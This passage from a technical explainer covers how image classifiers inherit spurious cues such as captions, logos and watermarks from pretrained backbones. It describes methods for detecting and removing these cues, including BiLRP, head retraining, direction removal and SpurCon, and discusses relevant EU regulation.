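No study seems to have directly compared ImageNet, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP weights on the same misleading cues. Such a study would need backbones of similar size, since size alone made a difference of 23 points within the DINOv2 family. It would also need to fit every head the same way. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found that worst-group accuracy with frozen features depends on how a developer rescales them before fitting the head. Two studies of the same backbone could therefore report different levels of reliance on a cue.

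## Finding and removing inherited cues

A developer can test for an inherited cue with image-editing software and a few extra training runs. She changes the cue in a picture, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. It is harder to tell whether a response to the cue was inherited, because the network may have learned the same cue from her own target data.

### Testing a suspected cue

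The orchard developer first lists cues that might affect her model's predictions. She includes watermarks, text and unusual backgrounds because ImageNet networks are known to respond to them. She adds captions, which appear on her photographs of scabbed leaves but not on those of healthy leaves, and fingers, because growers will often hold the leaf they photograph.

To test whether captions affect the network's predictions, the developer takes 200 new photographs of healthy leaves and makes two copies of each. She adds a caption across the bottom of one copy and fills the same area of the other with texture copied from its surroundings. She uses the second copy to measure how many errors come from simply covering part of the leaf. A plain grey strip would be a poor choice because the attention head that Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied responded to a grey square even more than to letters. She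 can use the same filling technique to remove a cue that her photographs already contain.

She then trains six classifiers. Three train on her photographs as they are, one starting from random weights, one from ImageNet weights and one from another backbone. The other three have the same starting points, but she first crops the caption area out of every training photograph, including those of healthy leaves, because otherwise the cropping itself would distinguish the classes. The table gives invented counts of how many of the 200 healthy leaves each classifier labels as scabbed.

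| Starting weights | Captions in training | Area filled | Caption added | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | On scabbed leaves | 40 | 104 | 64 |
| ImageNet | On scabbed leaves | 10 | 130 | 120 |
| Another backbone | On scabbed leaves | 8 | 58 | 50 |
| Random | Cropped out | 42 | 44 | 2 |
| ImageNet | Cropped out | 10 | 34 | 24 |
| Another backbone | Cropped out | 8 | 12 | 4 |

With the captions cropped out, a classifier can't learn from the training photographs to associate captions with scab. The ImageNet classifier still makes 24 extra errors, compared with 2 for the one trained from scratch, so about 22 come from the ImageNet weights. If both classifiers had made 24 extra errors, a likelier explanation would be that small dark letters look like scab.

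Leaving the captions in adds 62 errors for the network trained from scratch and 96 for the ImageNet network. A network can therefore learn this shortcut without pretraining, but the ImageNet network learns it more thoroughly. The extra 34 errors depend on both the ImageNet features and the captions in the target data, so they cannot be attributed to either alone. The comparison is slightly uneven because the network trained from scratch already mislabels 40 leaves and has fewer left to get wrong.

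She should repeat each training run with different random seeds, because a difference of two or three leaves could easily be due to chance. With only 320 training photographs, the network trained from scratch may also be too inaccurate to be a useful comparison. Some of the networks in *Source Matters* classified almost every X-ray as healthy, which made them look resistant to the cue. If that happens, the other backbone is a better comparison, provided it doesn't share the suspected bias. CLIP would be a bad choice because it also responds to text.

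Finally, she runs a shifted test on real photographs, with captions on the healthy leaves and none on the scabbed ones. She uses real photographs because captions she draws herself may differ from printed ones in ways that affect a network's output. They also show how the classifier handles scabbed leaves without captions, which the 200 healthy leaves can't show.

### Searching for cues that nobody listed

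This procedure tests only the cues on the list. Few developers would think to include Chinese watermarks on cartons unless they had read about them, and their own photographs might not contain any.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues searched for shortcuts in networks trained without class labels. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Their method, BiLRP, explains why a network gives two pictures similar features. It needs no labels for a new task and no prior guess about what the cue might be.

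The similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of their matching features. BiLRP traces each feature back to the parts of the picture that produced it, then divides the product among pairs of parts. Suppose a feature has a value of 2 in one photograph of a truck, with 1.5 from a logo and 0.5 from the truck itself. In a second photograph, its value is 3, with 2 from the logo and 1 from the truck. The feature contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the similarity, and the pair of logos accounts for 1.5 × 2 = 3, or half. A person could see from this breakdown that the network had matched the pictures largely by their logos.

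Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. SimCLR and a similar method, Barlow Twins, matched them by the trucks themselves. On photographs of fish, all three networks responded to the people holding or standing near the fish and hardly at all to the fish.

The researchers checked whether these matches affected classification. They fitted new heads to eight truck classes and sixteen fish classes from ImageNet, then added a logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures containing people and balanced the classes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

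| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The network trained with labels was generally the most stable, so a developer who replaces ordinary ImageNet weights with weights learned without labels may add a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the networks learn. SimCLR and Barlow Twins compare crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is easy to match across crops. CLIP matches pictures with captions, and names and written words help with that task. CLIP was also trained on different pictures, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

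They also examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, and found that it matched X-rays of COVID-19 patients by their text annotations. A classifier built on it scored 88.6%, but in one of the two collections it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the X-rays labelled negative, though this was only 10 of 25 test images. All the COVID-19 cases came from that collection, so the classifier could also have learned to recognise the collection from the target data.

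The most unexpected cue the researchers found was the way software shrinks a picture. PatchCore, a system for spotting manufacturing defects, uses a frozen pretrained network to extract features from a picture of a product, then compares them with stored features from flawless ones. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths edges more, PatchCore's F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The new method improved picture quality but removed fine detail that the system partly depended on. Blurring every picture before analysis raised the score to 0.97 with the original method and 0.96 with the new one.

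Other searches look inside the network. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), Chen, Li and Peng train a second network to reproduce part of a vision transformer's calculations with units that each respond to something recognisable, such as wheels or windows. The weights between these units show how one could influence another, but a large weight means little if the two never respond to the same picture. Chen and colleagues therefore use

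strength of link = (share of cases in which both units respond) × (weight between them).

Comparing the weights with how often concepts occur together can point to a possible shortcut. To check that the strongest links matter, Chen and colleagues switched off the ten most strongly linked concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes. An ordinary transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, but only to 66% when they switched off random concepts. The method finds concepts that the network uses, but a person still has to decide which ones are good signs of a class, such as wheels for a bus, and which aren't, such as a logo. Chen and colleagues believe they are the first to look for spurious correlations without domain knowledge, though *DORA* and BiLRP had much the same aim.

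To find the head that focused on the corner, Muhumuza and Kalenzi ranked all 144 heads by the most attention each gave to a single patch. It scored about three times as high as the next head. The same search found heads in two other transformers that focused on the corner in 80% and 88% of 200 X-rays. This ranking would probably miss a cue spread over the whole picture, such as noise, because the response wouldn't be as concentrated.

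A developer who can't see a network's weights can still search its outputs for inherited cues. *UNBOX* (2026) generates pictures that a classifier labels with high confidence, and it collects words that describe them. For one classifier's "baseball player" class, the results pointed to outdoor sports settings more than to anything specific to baseball. Like the other searches, this one produces suspected cues, which the developer can test by changing real pictures.

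### Retraining only the head

Once a developer has identified a cue, training a new head is often the remedy that takes the least computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the balanced head that Izmailov and colleagues later used to compare backbones. They fit the head by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and average the results from ten balanced selections of held-out pictures.

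The method works if the features already describe the object well. To check this, the researchers trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. The network's worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% on the ordinary test, but it reached 94% on birds cut out and pasted onto plain grey. A network trained with balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on the same grey images. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but its answers depended more on the backgrounds.

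A balanced head greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group in two standard datasets. It lowered average accuracy by about four percentage points when the test data had the same mix of groups as the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
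| CelebA, hair colour | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |

A new head can only partly change an ImageNet network's preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues froze an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained a new head on ImageNet photographs repainted in random styles. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the repainted photographs gives a shape bias of 81.4%.

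Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the shape bias of the backbone used in Geirhos and colleagues' best object detector. It was 20.5%, slightly lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's. They think the network's features capture shape well but its head still gives more weight to texture. If so, the shape bias of the complete network is a poor guide to how useful its backbone will be.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks can discard important attributes in their later layers, before they reach the head. They fit the new classifier to selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. However, this method requires the developer to store and choose among many more features.

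The need for balanced pictures is a bigger obstacle, because someone has to label the cue in the held-out pictures, and those pictures have to include the rare combinations. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method by Qiu and others that avoids the group labels by giving more weight to held-out pictures with large errors. This method can't help with a cue that appears in none of the pictures. If the orchard photographs contain no captions, the developer has to add some to both classes. When Salman and colleagues did much the same with their yellow square, some bias remained in the frozen backbone.

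### Removing the cue from the features

Dropping the features that respond most to a watermark worked on one frozen network, but many features respond to both the cue and the object. Suppose one feature equals bird + background and another equals bird − background. Deleting either one leaves a mixture, but adding them gives 2 × bird, so the bird can be separated from the background only by combining the features.

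In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested how far real features are mixed in this way. They froze an ImageNet ResNet-50 and used outlines of the birds in Waterbirds to measure whether each feature responded more to the bird or to the background. Fitting a head to only the 100 most bird-focused features, instead of all 2,048, raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. With DINOv2, keeping only the most bird-focused features made the results worse, apparently because few of its features responded mainly to either the bird or the background.

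They then trained a linear transformation to split the features into three parts, one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background and one for everything else. During this training, they repeated pictures from the rare groups so that bird and background were no longer correlated. A head fitted to the bird part of the ResNet-50 features reached 78.7%, and keeping only that part's 20 main directions of variation raised this to 81.7%.

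Darbinyan and colleagues compare these results with an upper bound of 82.9%, the average for heads trained on pictures with balanced backgrounds. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% by training a head on balanced data on top of a frozen ImageNet ResNet-50, so 82.9% isn't a true limit. Darbinyan and colleagues used no penalty on the weights and say that other ways of fitting the head may do better. Their experiment shows that a cue can be hard to delete even when it is known, but may overstate how hard the cue is to work around.

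Another approach removes a single direction from the features and leaves the head alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues typically found the direction from 500 pictures with the cue and 500 without. To measure how well the edit repairs marked pictures, they use

disparity = (accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy on marked pictures after editing) / (accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy on marked pictures before editing).

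A disparity of 0 means full recovery, and 1 means no improvement. If a watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% and editing brings it back to 84%, the disparity is 6/30 = 0.2.

In two watermark tests with SigLIP, a linear support vector machine detected the watermark very well, but removing the direction it found left disparities of 0.39 and 0.69. Removing the difference between the average features of marked and unmarked pictures instead left disparities of only 0.11 and 0.19.

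One possible reason is that a watermark can change several features, while a detector can work from the clearest one alone. Suppose the watermark raises two features by 2 each, and the second also varies widely between ordinary photographs. A detector would rely mainly on the first feature, so removing the detector's direction would leave most of the change in the second. The difference between the average features of images with and without the watermark includes both changes, but removing that direction also erases any ordinary information that lies along it.

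Removing an attribute's direction can sharply change accuracy on images that don't have the attribute. Zaigrajew and colleagues used DINOv2 features to classify gender in CelebA portraits, then removed the directions for 39 other attributes one at a time. On portraits without the removed attribute, accuracy changed by an average of 15.3 points when the direction came from the difference in averages, compared with 0.02 points when it came from a support vector machine. The best method for a watermark may therefore be the worst for an attribute closely tied to the task. The researchers didn't test an ImageNet ResNet-50.

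Kauffmann and colleagues edited CLIP by removing the outputs that responded most to text from one early layer. Accuracy on trucks with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures stayed at about 85%. A single correction like this could serve every system built on the backbone, but it could also harm a system that needs to read text, which the truck test wouldn't reveal.

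### Predicting the cue labels

Labelling a cue in thousands of pictures is expensive, particularly if a doctor has to do it. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) need only ten labelled pictures from each combination of class and cue. Chest X-rays with or without a collapsed lung, and with or without a medical device, have four combinations, so they need 40 pictures. They average the features of the X-rays with a device, separately average those of the X-rays without one, and give every other X-ray the label of the closer average. These predicted labels had an AUC of 0.973 for devices on X-rays and 0.809 for rulers in photographs of skin.

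SpurCon then trains a small network on top of the frozen backbone to give pictures of the same class similar features. The training puts the most weight on pairs from the same patient that differ in the cue. For example, two X-rays of a patient's collapsed lung, taken before and after doctors insert a drain, should get nearly the same features. Without patient records, the method can use the class and the cue alone.

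The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The plain and weighted heads are logistic regressions trained on the same frozen features that SpurCon uses, and the weighted one gives more weight to rare groups.

| Dataset and cue | Plain head | Weighted head | Kirichenko and colleagues' method | SpurCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 58.1 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 87.1 |
| Chest X-rays, devices | 35.6 | 71.0 | 58.6 | 73.0 |
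| Skin photographs, rulers | 0.0 | 58.6 | 26.9 | 65.0 |

The comparison with Kirichenko and colleagues' method isn't fair, because Nadir and colleagues ran that method on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and their own, SpurCon, on CLIP or its medical counterpart, BiomedCLIP. The weighted head is a better baseline, and SpurCon beats it by 2 points on X-rays and 6 to 8 on the other two datasets. Most of the improvement on X-rays comes from knowing which pictures have devices and weighting them accordingly.

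The zero for skin photographs probably has little to do with rulers. Only 115 of the 6,345 test pictures show a malignant growth, so a classifier that called everything benign would be right 98.2% of the time, which is exactly the plain head's average accuracy. Only 27 of the malignant pictures include a ruler, so each one changes that group's accuracy by almost four percentage points. SpurCon's average accuracy on this dataset was 80.3%, which would mean many more false alarms.

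Mistakes in the labels reduce the benefit. When the researchers made 20% of the experts' labels wrong, worst-group accuracy on skin photographs fell to 58.9%, about the same as with the weighted head. When they corrupted 20% of the predicted labels, it fell to 54.7%.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Knowledge of the cue | Labels or extra pictures | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the head | Yes | Held-out pictures with cue labels and every combination of class and cue | Features |
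| Sort the features | Yes | A cue label for every training picture | Features |
| SpurCon | Yes | About ten labelled pictures per combination | Features |
| Remove one direction | Yes | Up to 500 pictures with the cue and 500 without | Features |
| Remove parts of an early layer | Yes | Pictures that show which parts respond to the cue | Backbone weights |
| Rebalance the target data | Yes | New, edited or reweighted training pictures | Training process |
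| Change the backbone | No | None | Another set of weights |

Changing the backbone is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require the developer to know the cue, but she still has to test for a cue to tell whether the change helped. Someone who sees only a classifier's answers through a web service can't apply any of the remedies. Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another, so a developer who corrects one cue should rerun the tests for the others.

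### What the documentation and the law require

A developer will find little for her list in the documentation for common weights. PyTorch's page for ResNet-50 covers accuracy, file size, the number of weights, preprocessing and the training recipe. Hugging Face's card for the timm version adds compute requirements, references and a comparison with other models. Neither reports sensitivity to watermarks or backgrounds, or accuracy on any shifted test of the kind described here. Hugging Face's general template for model cards has a section for bias, risks and limitations, but the timm card doesn't include one.

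The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, doesn't specifically require developers to test a reused backbone for inherited cues. The closest requirement is in Article 10, which applies to high-risk systems such as many medical devices and doesn't take effect for them until after 2026. Providers will have to examine their training, validation and testing data "in view of possible biases" that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

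Whether that examination has to include ImageNet is open to interpretation. Article 3 defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". In a system with a frozen backbone, most of the parameters were fitted using ImageNet photographs, so a literal reading would include them. A developer could reply that she trained only the head, so her training data are only the pictures she used for that.

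The Act is clearer about documentation. Annex IV requires the technical file for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties" and how the provider used or changed them. A provider could meet that requirement by naming the weights and the fine-tuning method, without testing for any inherited cues. Article 25 requires component suppliers to give providers the information they need, but it exempts most free and open-source components, probably including PyTorch's ResNet-50.

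Medical software in the EU already falls under the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745). Annex I requires developers to follow the state of the art in risk management, verification and validation. The regulation doesn't mention pretrained weights, but a manufacturer who knows that a backbone responds to text on X-rays would have good reason to test for it under this requirement.
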